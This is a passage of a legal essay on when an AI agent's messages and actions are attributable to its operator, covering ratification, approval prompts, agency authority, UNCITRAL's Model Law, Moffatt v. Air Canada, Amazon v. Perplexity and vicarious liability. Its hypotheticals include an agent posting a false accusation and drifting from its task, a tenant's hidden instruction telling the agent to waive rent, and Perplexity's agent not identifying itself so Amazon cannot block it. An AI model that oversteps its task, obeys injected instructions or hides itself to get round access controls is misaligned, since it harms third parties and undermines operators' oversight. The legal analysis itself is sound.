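Ratification creates rights as well as burdens: a principal who ratifies a good bargain can usually hold the other side to it. The simple explanation that courts believe people who accept a burden and distrust people who claim a benefit is therefore only partly right.

A better explanation is that the assent has to achieve something different in each case. People take on contracts by agreeing to them, so it makes sense that later agreement can supply what was missing at the time. But an author is the person the expression came from, and agreeing to it later does not change where it came from. Ratification does not change the past either. The words "as if" in the definition mean that the principal had not given permission, but the law gives the act the same consequences it would have had with permission.

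It also matters who else is affected. A tenant who receives an offer from the landlord's address expects to deal with the landlord, so ratification gives the tenant roughly the bargain they thought they had. A copyright, by contrast, restricts everybody, including people who never agreed to anything. Even contract law limits what a principal can gain through ratification, by forbidding partial acceptance and letting the outsider withdraw. Outsiders need much less protection from a person who volunteers to take on a burden.

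This explanation works less well for wrongs such as the false post, because people do not normally become liable for defamation by agreeing to accept liability. Perhaps the employer is held liable there because someone who learns of a wrong and approves of it should not be better off than someone who ordered it. But that reason concerns the employer's later conduct and does not show that the employer controlled the original act.

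People can acquire a copyright by agreement, for instance by buying it, but only if someone already owns it. American law recognises no copyright owner for a picture if an AI system produced all the expression in it.

### Clicking "allow"

Many AI agents show the user what they are about to do and ask for permission. Suppose the landlord's agent had displayed the discount email and the landlord had clicked "allow". Under American law, the click would not make the landlord the email's author, although the landlord might be the author of any sentences they rewrote. The click would, however, give the tenant excellent evidence that the landlord had agreed to the discount. This would technically be advance permission rather than ratification, but it raises the same doubt about whether the person knew what they were accepting.

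Some systems also offer a "don't ask again" button. DeMott notes that in agency law a principal can consent beforehand to everything an agent does on their behalf, without approving each deal, but that open-ended ratification has no effect because the principal must specify which conduct they accept. Under a related rule in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal can consent to what would otherwise be disloyalty by the agent only if the consent concerns a particular act, or a specified type of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course. That would be a sensible limit on "don't ask again" too. A landlord who clicks the button on a rent reminder has plausibly agreed to the next reminder, but not to an accusation on a message board.

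### How people use approval prompts

Data can partly show how much thought people give these clicks, and much of the public data comes from one developer, Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest came from other businesses' software that runs on Anthropic's models, where they could see only individual actions.

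At the time, Claude Code asked by default for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how experienced users supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

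This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users were guarding against harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed all along from those who gave up early.

In the sample from other businesses, which contained 998,481 actions, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so human involvement was least common where the agent's actions would be hardest to predict. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any later human review in a customer's own systems. Being "involved in some way" is also a much lower standard than reading and approving an action.

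Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) contains more direct evidence. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. To find out whether people would notice a harmful command, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

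Readers have reason to discount these figures somewhat, since Anthropic was making the case for a new feature and the testers worked in a test environment where they had no code of their own to lose. But low stakes do not easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on, because the stakes did not change. Boredom may have contributed. Even if people are three times as careful with their own projects, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

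Auto mode, the feature Anthropic was promoting, replaces most prompts with an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, unless users or their administrators had chosen otherwise, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but many users will usually not be asked to approve individual actions. Any link between them and a particular action will then have to come from the permission they gave at the start or from what they do once they find out about it.

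Even when a person clicks to approve each result, a log of 200 approvals is poor evidence that they knew the material facts each time. Those approvals may still bind the person who clicked. The tenant cannot see whether the landlord read the discount email, so it would be unfair to make the tenant's bargain depend on it. A landlord who knew they were clicking without reading would also have little reason to complain. But holding the landlord to a discount on this basis is different from blaming them for a false accusation as if they had written it.

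### The moral crumple zone

An approval step can also direct blame at the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human supervisor of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut off the emergency pumps, which made things much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage set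 off the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems too, but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident and made it more severe, but she argues that they got too large a share of the blame compared with the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. Her argument shows that being the last person to touch the controls is a bad measure of how much blame someone deserves, not that a human supervisor should never be blamed. She saw the same danger for the safety driver of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, and Elish noted that the driver might face a manslaughter charge.

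A clerk at a letting agency whose employer expects them to approve 300 messages a day is a better example of a moral crumple zone than the landlord, who chose the software, connected the accounts and stood to collect the rent. The clerk did not choose the system, cannot change its settings, and will fall behind if they read everything, but their name is on every approval. An article on AIhub adds that people who continually correct a system's failures may get no credit when it works, because others credit the system for being reliable. The clerk could easily be blamed for the system's failures without having the authority to fix them or getting credit when it works.

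### Approval when refusal was possible

A reasonable reply to Elish is that approval should still count, but only if the person knew what was at stake and could in practice have refused. Ratification already requires knowledge, and it makes some allowance for people who had little choice. For example, if an agent lends out the principal's money without permission and the borrower becomes insolvent, the principal can file a claim in the bankruptcy without forgiving the agent. Trying to limit a loss is poor evidence that the principal was happy with the loan.

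An AI agent's approval prompt would have to describe the action in terms the user can judge. Most landlords could judge "Send an offer of a 20% discount to your tenant", but not a line of code. The prompts would also have to be few enough for someone to read, and refusing would have to be a realistic option. People do seem to respond to meaningful questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though many who rejected plans may simply have preferred a different approach. Desai and Riedl similarly want AI agents to explain their actions before taking them, so that users can prevent mistakes as well as correct them.

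Anthropic argues that effective oversight does not require approving every action, as long as a person can intervene "when it matters". This is convincing for code that someone will review before using it, but much less so for a post on a public message board, which other landlords may read before anyone can take it down.

The standard should depend on whether people had a fair chance to find out what they were approving, even if they didn't take it. Otherwise, a landlord who clicked through every prompt could plead ignorance while one who read the same prompts could not, which would reward people for not reading. The landlord had a fair chance with only three messages to check, unlike the clerk, who had 300.

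Developers also decide what the prompts look like and how often they appear. Anthropic has published a study in which people approved more than 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so any developer will struggle to argue that a user who clicked "allow" took over all the responsibility for the outcome.

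## Authority: when an AI agent's dealings bind the person it acts for

When nobody reads an AI agent's messages before they go out, only something the operator did earlier can link the operator to them. Agency law has long dealt with this situation among people, since a principal may not learn the terms of an authorised deal until it is binding. For example, a lease can bind a landlord who neither drafted it nor chose the tenant, as long as the letting agent who did had authority. Authority is usually much easier to show than copyright authorship, which depends on who determined the details.

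### Actual authority

Under the American Law Institute's definition, a legal agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the act done. The principal's unspoken wishes do not count, nor does the agent's wishful reading of the instructions. A vague instruction can give quite wide authority, because it leaves the agent to work out what the principal would want.

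Suppose the landlord had said "get the late rent paid" to a human letting agent. The agent could reasonably believe that the landlord wanted reminder letters, but not that the landlord wanted a false accusation posted on a message board. The discount is arguable, because creditors often offer one for prompt payment, but it gives away the landlord's money and a careful agent might have asked first.

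The definition fits software awkwardly because it refers to what the agent believes. A court could ask instead what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instruction. This would change the test little, since the belief has to be reasonable anyway. Deciding which communications to count is harder. The landlord typed five words, but the developer and the firm that assembled the product probably gave the AI agent further instructions, which can't show what the landlord wanted because the landlord never saw them. The landlord's conduct can also be evidence. Connecting the message board account suggests that the landlord wanted the agent to post something there.

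### Apparent authority

Apparent authority protects outsiders like the tenant, who cannot see what the landlord told the agent. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's own words or conduct. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes two cases that show how far this protection extends.

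In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company hired singers to perform live so that audiences could compare them with its recordings. The company had told its agent to promise payment only out of what each recital earned. The agent promised the singers unconditional fees, which was normal in the music business. The court held the company liable because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit on the agent's authority.

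In the second case, Albert Arillotta emailed the railway company CSX about buying old railcars for scrap. CSX let him take the cars away, but his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. His own company no longer existed by the time of the suit, so CSX sued Recovery Express, which had let him share its office and given him an email address with its domain name. The court ruled for Recovery Express in 2006, reasoning that an email address shows that a person has some association with a company but not what they may do on its behalf. If an address were enough, the court said, every employee, "down to the night watchman", could bind the company to the same contracts as its president.

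Both cases apply fairly well to AI agents. If the landlord had privately told the agent never to offer more than 5% off, and it offered 20%, *Kidd* suggests that the landlord could not rely on the private limit against a tenant who had good reason to think the landlord had put the agent in charge of the arrears. The railcar case suggests that an AI agent's own assurance that it can do a deal is not enough to establish its authority, because the outsider's belief has to come from something the principal did. An AI agent that offers to trade on a marketplace, claiming to buy for a well-known company, is in much the same position as Arillotta.

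DeMott adds that apparent authority helps an outsider when the principal gave permission but denies it after the deal turns out badly, and the outsider can't prove otherwise. AI agents may make such denials harder, since they often leave a written record of their instructions. But the operator usually holds that record, so the tenant would have to obtain it first.

Apparent authority does not fit the landlord's case neatly. It concerns a belief that someone else may act for the principal, but the discount email came from the landlord's own address. The tenant presumably thought the landlord had written it, and did not know that anyone else was involved. No court is likely to let the landlord off for this reason, but it suggests that the AI agent was in some ways more like a writing tool than a letting agent.

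### Whether software can be a legal agent

In DeMott's view, a computer program cannot be a legal agent. Agency is a relationship that both sides consent to, and both must be persons, meaning that they can hold legal rights and owe obligations. Unlike a company, a program cannot do this. The commentary in the Restatement likewise treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. A more capable AI model would be no closer to qualifying, because legal agency depends little on intelligence. A child, for example, can be a legal agent, and can even bind an adult to a contract that the child would be too young to make personally.

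An operator who insists that its software was not a legal agent tends to end up worse off. Someone without a legal agent cannot be a principal, so the operator gives up the limits on authority that protect principals. DeMott compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, and argues that if it malfunctions, even in ways nobody anticipated, the user is in the same position as with any other faulty machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability because an employee was off on a "frolic", doing something outside the job, but DeMott does not think a malfunctioning program is comparable.

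Suppose a gardener asks an AI agent to find some cheap tools, and the agent opens an account on a marketplace and agrees to buy a van. If a human assistant had done this, the assistant would have had no actual authority, and the gardener would have done nothing to make the seller think otherwise. The seller would have to pursue the assistant, because someone who claims authority they do not have can usually be made to pay for the loss. If the AI agent counts only as a tool, the gardener has agreed to buy the van and can escape the contract only if the law on contractual mistakes allows it.

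The comparison with a typewriter describes AI agents poorly, because an agent can make choices that a typewriter cannot, such as which van to buy. It works better as a rule about who should bear the risk, because the gardener chose the software and could have put a spending limit on it, while the seller could do neither and cannot sue the software.

One reply is that courts can borrow the rules of agency without giving software the legal status of an agent. A judge can ask what the operator's instructions reasonably covered, and what the other side reasonably believed, without finding that the program consented to anything or owes anyone loyalty. This seems right, and the landlord's case above had to be analysed in roughly this way. But agency law protects principals from unauthorised deals partly because the outsider can sue the agent instead. An AI agent can't be sued, so if a court gave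 its operator the same protection, the van seller would bear the loss. Courts therefore have good reason to borrow the rules that hold operators to what they led others to believe, but less reason to borrow the rules that release them. An operator has a much better claim to be released when the other side could tell that something had gone wrong.

### Electronic agents in American statutes

American legislators dealt with automated contracting long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual". The landlord's AI agent easily fits this definition. In the official commentary, an electronic agent is, despite its name, a machine and the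 tool of the person who uses it. DeMott notes that an electronic agent is not a "person" under UETA or its federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act.

The E-SIGN Act (U.S. Code, 2011) prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it. So the landlord could not escape the discount merely because software had offered it. But the electronic agent's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and the Act leaves it to other law to decide when it is. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, but that gives a court little help in deciding whose act it was.

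The condition probably caused few problems at the time. UETA's drafters were thinking of programs that respond within the limits of their programming, such as one that reorders stock when a warehouse runs low. Someone has chosen the supplier, the quantity and the trigger, so it is easy to accept that the order is the company's. The operator of an AI agent may have chosen none of these.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

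UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Much like the E-SIGN Act, Article 5 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it. Article 7 goes further by setting rules for deciding who an automated system's actions are attributed to.

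If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whether an AI agent's dealings bind the person it acts for, as they might through a trading platform's rules, that procedure applies. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms that businesses could use, prepared in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The European Law Institute had not yet approved the May draft.

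Most tenants and landlords will have no such agreement, so article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to UNCITRAL's guide, this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, which a court decides objectively from all the circumstances. The court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the particular action, who benefited, what kind of contract it was, and what is customary in the trade or between the parties. The person does not have to know about the individual steps, and the court does not have to find out what they were thinking.

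Control is therefore only one factor under article 7. In American copyright law, a person who did not control the expression gets no copyright, however much they arranged or stood to gain. Under article 7, the landlord has the strongest link to the discount offer, even without having helped to word it, because the landlord deployed the agent and would receive the rent. UNCITRAL also gives more weight to benefit than agency law does. DeMott describes a case in which a sponsor had paid $8,000 towards a website and presumably expected some benefit from it, but the judges agreed that this did not make the website's operator the sponsor's agent.

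The guide does not explain how to weigh the factors against each other, so courts could reach different answers in close cases. Suppose a letting agency deployed the AI agent on the landlord's behalf and controls its settings, but most of the money goes to the landlord. According to UNCITRAL, article 7 leaves agency law in place. A court could therefore attribute the email to the letting agency, then apply the ordinary rules on authority to decide whether the agency's offer binds the landlord. The Model Law also does not cover the relationship between a user and the company that supplies the system, so a shopper whose AI agent favours the developer's partners would need some other law to make a claim against the developer.

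UNCITRAL also considered a rule on how to establish what a person intended or knew when an automated system acted for them. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone started operating it. The drafters left the rule out because legal requirements vary so much, and decided that judges should work out the relevant factors case by case.

### When the other side should have known

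Article 7 attributes both ordinary and surprising actions to the user. The optional article 8 starts from the principle that a party who uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of what the system produces, but it gives the user some protection. The other party cannot rely on an action when two conditions are both met: the user could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

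Applied to the landlord, article 8 gives sensible results:

- The AI agent offers 20% off the arrears for prompt payment. The landlord could reasonably have expected something like this, so the tenant can rely on it.
- The agent offers to cancel a year's rent in return for a poem. The landlord could not have expected this and the tenant must have realised it, so the tenant cannot rely on it.
- The agent offers to extend the tenancy for two years at the current rent if the tenant pays by Friday. The landlord may well not have expected this, but the tenant had no particular reason to be suspicious. The tenant can rely on it.

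The last case is the most contentious, because an innocent landlord loses to an innocent tenant. The result seems right, since only the landlord could have restricted what the agent could offer. Apparent authority gives a similar result by protecting only reasonable beliefs, but it requires more of the outsider, who has to trace the belief to something the principal did. Under the Model Law, once a court has attributed the action to the landlord, the tenant can rely on it unless both conditions are met.

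It is less clear what a user of an AI agent can "reasonably have expected". UNCITRAL's guide suggests a test in which the court looks at the particular action and what the user could have anticipated at the time. This is better than relying on the common knowledge that AI agents sometimes do strange things, because then no action would ever be unexpected and article 8 would protect nobody. Information about how the system works may be relevant, but the guide accepts that users may not understand it.

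The same general knowledge also gives a tenant more reason to question a bizarre offer if they know it comes from an AI agent than if they think the landlord wrote it. An operator may therefore find it easier to disown an agent's worst mistakes if the agent identifies itself as AI, which gives operators a practical reason to disclose it.

Article 8 also covers programming errors and interference by outsiders. If the tenant emails a hidden instruction telling the agent to waive the rent, the tenant cannot rely on the waiver, because the tenant knows that the landlord did not expect it. If a stranger plants the instruction, an unsuspecting tenant can still rely on the waiver unless it was so generous that the tenant should have been suspicious. The article does not cover a person's own typing errors, which a separate UN convention deals with.

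### Air Canada's chatbot

Few legal decisions deal with machines that communicate on behalf of a business. The best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small claims tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later told him that the airline did not allow this.

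Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and found for Moffatt.

Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person. Under agency law, companies are often responsible for what their representatives tell customers in the course of their jobs. The tribunal therefore did not need to choose between the tool theory and the agency theory, since Air Canada loses under both.

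Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and he had reasonably relied on what it told him. This is a claim for a careless false statement, and it does not make the bereavement discount a term of his contract. The decision is therefore narrower than people sometimes suggest when they cite *Moffatt* as settling that a chatbot's promises bind the company. The landlord's tenant would want the discount itself, and *Moffatt* supports that claim only indirectly.

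### Amazon v. Perplexity

Authority concerns what an operator allows an AI agent to do on the operator's behalf, but some actions also need someone else's permission. If someone sends a friend to collect a parcel from a shop, the shop can still refuse to let the friend in. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in dispute since 2025 over whether a website can likewise refuse an AI agent sent by a user.

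Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon at the user's request. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not permit this, and told the company again afterwards. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

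Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. In March 2026, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case, then set it aside on August 4.

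The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The statute applies to "whoever" does so without authorisation, and the court took "whoever" to mean a person. Since Perplexity's Assistant is a tool, either the customer or Perplexity had to be the one accessing Amazon. Amazon argued that it was Perplexity, because Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant. Perplexity replied that the Assistant has no intent apart from what the user tells it to do. The court decided that it was the customer, noting that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

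The Ninth Circuit's reasons apply mainly to hacking law, so the ruling is a weaker precedent for attributing an AI agent's actions to its operator than it first appears. The statute is primarily criminal, so the court resolved any ambiguity against liability. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity to break in. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort or whether the answer would change if Perplexity exercised more control over the Assistant.

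The court found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so it did not have to decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the website objects. The same court's decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) suggests that it sometimes isn't. In that case, a company caused promotional messages to go out on Facebook with its users' consent, and the court held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The judges in Amazon's case distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the court there had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook.

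Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are the "best positioned" to guard against the rogue actions of AI agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10 and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint of September 21, in which it also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If this is true, it could matter a good deal, because the August ruling depended on the court's understanding of how the Assistant works. There seems to have been no later ruling by early December.

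Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before it filed the amended complaint. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. In a popup, Amazon told shoppers that an unauthorised AI agent violated its conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon compares AI shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable, although Amazon has its own AI agents and a commercial interest in keeping others out. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, but noted that the ruling did not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service.

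The court held that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, which protected Perplexity from the hacking claim. But the customer is then presumably also the one who breaks Amazon's terms by sending an AI agent there, which makes the customer a more obvious person to blame than Perplexity for a breach of contract. Amazon has little reason to sue its own shoppers, but it could close their accounts.

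The landlord may have the same problem with the message board. By connecting the account, the landlord gave the AI agent permission to post there, but if the board bans automated posts, the landlord cannot waive the ban.

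## The right to control: when an employer answers for work it did not direct

The landlord almost certainly never authorised the false accusation on the message board, so the rules on authority do little to help the tenant it harmed. But employers often have to pay for things their employees did without authority, because they had the right to control how those employees worked. American copyright law uses the same idea to decide when an employer owns what someone else created. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Community for Creative Non-Violence et al. v. Reid* (1989), a dispute between a charity and the sculptor it had commissioned.

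### The charity and the sculptor

In the autumn of 1985, the Community for Creative Non-Violence (CCNV), a Washington charity for homeless people, planned a modern Nativity scene for a Christmas pageant. Its members decided to show a life-sized homeless family huddled on a steam grate. James Earl Reid, a Baltimore sculptor, agreed to make the three figures for no more than $15,000 and to donate his own labour. The two sides did not sign a contract or discuss copyright.

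CCNV supervised Reid fairly closely. Mitch Snyder, one of its trustees, took him to see people sleeping on grates, and from then on Reid sketched only reclining figures. Reid wanted suitcases or shopping bags for the family's belongings, but CCNV insisted on a shopping cart. After the pageant, Snyder planned to take the sculpture on tour, but Reid objected that the material was too weak to travel. Each then applied to register the copyright.

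CCNV relied on the rule about works made for hire. Copyright normally belongs first to the person who created the work, but when an employee creates something as part of the job, the employer counts as its author. A commissioned work can also qualify, but only if it falls into one of nine categories, such as translations and contributions to films, and both sides agree in writing. Sculpture is not one of the nine, so CCNV had to show that Reid was its employee.

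The Copyright Act does not define "employee". CCNV argued that anyone with the right to control the product was an employer. Several appeals courts had instead asked whether the hiring party actually controlled the making of the particular work. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both tests. People who commission a work can nearly always specify what they want, so CCNV's test would have turned many commissions into employment and made the nine categories largely pointless. The actual control test had no basis in the statute either, and it would have made planning impossible, because ownership would have depended on how closely the buyer supervised, which neither side could know until the work was nearly finished.

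The Court used the ordinary test from agency law instead. Under that test, a court considers whether the buyer had the right to control how the artist did the work, along with a dozen other factors, none of them decisive. CCNV had directed Reid enough to get the sculpture it wanted, but nearly everything else counted against it. Reid was a skilled worker who used his own tools in his own studio, in another city, for less than two months. He chose his own hours and assistants, and CCNV had no right to give him further projects. It paid him for completing one job and did not provide benefits or pay payroll taxes. He was therefore an independent contractor, and CCNV was not the author under this rule, although the Court left open whether they were joint authors.

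### Authorship without control over expression

If Reid had been an employee, CCNV would have owned the copyright even if it had left every artistic decision to him. A newspaper can be the legal author of a staff reporter's article that no editor changed. American copyright law therefore has a second way for an employer to be an author, which doesn't require it to have determined the expression. The landlord would be the author of the AI agent's emails if the agent could be an employee.

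Stephen Thaler claimed copyright, as the employer of his Creativity Machine, in a picture he said it had made autonomously, and failed at every stage. The Copyright Office's Review Board objected that he had no contract with the machine. The district court reasoned that the picture was never eligible for copyright, so there were no rights to pass to him even if he employed the machine. The D.C. Circuit read the statute, under which an employer is "considered the author", to mean that the rights in something a human created pass instantly to the employer.

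That conclusion relies heavily on the word "considered", but it fits the structure of the rule. Work made for hire moves authorship from one person to another, so a human must have created the expression, even though the employer need not have controlled it.

### How vicarious liability works

Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an employer is liable for a tort "committed by its employee acting within the scope of employment". According to *Vicarious Liability*, a casebook chapter, this liability does not depend on whether the employer was careless in hiring, training or supervising. A delivery firm can choose an excellent driver, train him perfectly, and still have to pay when he carelessly hits a cyclist on his round.

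An employee, for this purpose, is a legal agent whose principal "controls or has the right to control" how the work is done. An employer therefore cannot avoid liability merely by not supervising. In practice, the best evidence that an employer has this right is often that it has used it, as CCNV conceded in the sculpture case. The American Law Institute adds that an unpaid worker can still be an employee, so an AI agent's lack of wages would not by itself rule out treating it as one.

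Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's torts, because the client chooses the result but leaves the methods to the contractor. A homeowner who hires a roofing company will not usually have to pay when a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, but the passer-by can sue the company.

The employee must also have been acting within the scope of employment. An act falls outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Courts distinguish a detour, a minor deviation, from a frolic, a substantial departure for the employee's own ends. A driver who goes two streets out of his way for a sandwich has probably made a detour, and his employer remains liable if he causes an accident. If he spends the afternoon visiting a friend on the coast, he is on a frolic, and the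 employer is not liable for an accident there.

The scope of employment includes some acts the employer did not authorize. For example, a debt collector who threatens people may be breaking the firm's rules, but he is still collecting debts for the firm.

### An AI agent that departs from its task

The doctrine does not apply directly to an AI agent. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* points out that software cannot be an employee because it is not a person. It also cannot commit a tort for which an employer would be liable, and Thaler lost for much the same reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an AI agent cannot owe duties, so the law has to place them on someone else, such as the organisation that deployed it.

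Courts have a stronger reason to overcome this difficulty in tort than in copyright. If nobody is liable for a false accusation, the tenant bears the loss, whereas little harm is done if a picture has no author and anyone may copy it. A court could treat the operator as the employer and ask whether the act would have been a tort if a human employee had done it. This test works well enough for careless driving, but less well for wrongs that depend on what someone knew or meant.

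The landlord's right to control the agent looks quite like an employer's. The landlord can change the instructions at any time, disconnect the message board account, and switch the agent off without notice. Desai and Riedl argue that ordinary software engineering can address several of the usual worries about agents, arguably more firmly than the law restrains a human agent. For example, a landlord can forbid a human assistant to post online but can't stop him from opening his own account, whereas software with no access to any message board can't post on one.

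Several factors from the sculpture case also suggest that the AI agent is like an employee. The landlord can give it new tasks at any time, it does not choose its own hours, and the arrangement lasts as long as the subscription. Other factors count against employee status. The developer supplies the most important tool, and the landlord pays a company for a service and owes no payroll tax. The agent would still be closer to an employee than Reid was.

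The false post would probably be within the scope of employment. A human letting agent who posted it to shame the tenant into paying would still have been trying to collect money owed to the landlord. Many departures by AI agents are similar, because the agent pursues its assigned goal by unacceptable means. The idea of a frolic, in which an employee leaves the job to pursue personal business, fits AI agents poorly because they have no lives of their own.

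Some departures are harder to connect to the task. Suppose the landlord's agent comes across an investment scheme while reading email and starts recommending it to strangers. This does not serve the landlord's purposes, so it resembles a frolic. But if a court released the landlord from liability, the strangers could not sue the AI agent and would need a claim against the developer. This is a good reason to follow DeMott, who would not let the user of a malfunctioning program rely on the frolic rule. California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, similarly prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from offering the system's autonomy as a complete defence, though it does not settle how to divide responsibility among them.

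### Tool, collaboration or drift

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies the same doctrines but concludes that the developer usually answers for an AI agent's unexpected methods. The paper draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when, among other things, they intend to do so, their plans fit together, and each responds to what the other does. Yao does not think AI systems have such intentions. But users often treat an AI agent as a partner with a shared plan, and harm can follow when the agent departs from the plan the user has in mind. Yao wants courts to find where the agent departed from that plan by using its log, the timed record of its instructions, actions and approvals.

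The framework has three categories, one of which Yao divides in two:

| Kind of interaction | Example | Doctrine | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use, where a person controls each step | A search query | Product defects and failure to warn | The manufacturer, if the tool was defective |
| Collaborative planning, where a person sets the goal and the AI chooses the means | Arranging a speaking slot at a conference | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer for risky methods, and the user if they knowingly approved them |
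| Collaborative planning, where a person follows the AI's advice | A lawyer filing a brief that cites invented cases | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The developer if the system hid its uncertainty, or the professional if they ignored clear warnings |
| Autonomous drift, where the AI departs from any plan the user endorsed | A companion chatbot that comes to encourage self-harm | Frolic, then strict product liability | The developer |

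To sort a case, a court would ask four questions about the particular step that did the harm:

- Does the log show that a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences, or takes place outside the user's ordinary environment.

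An unauthorised step still counts as collaboration if it was a means to the user's goal. It counts as drift if nothing in the log connects it to that goal, or if the agent was pursuing a new goal that the user never had a chance to accept. If the step was high-risk, the agent should have asked first, but the risk alone does not determine whether the step was collaboration or drift.

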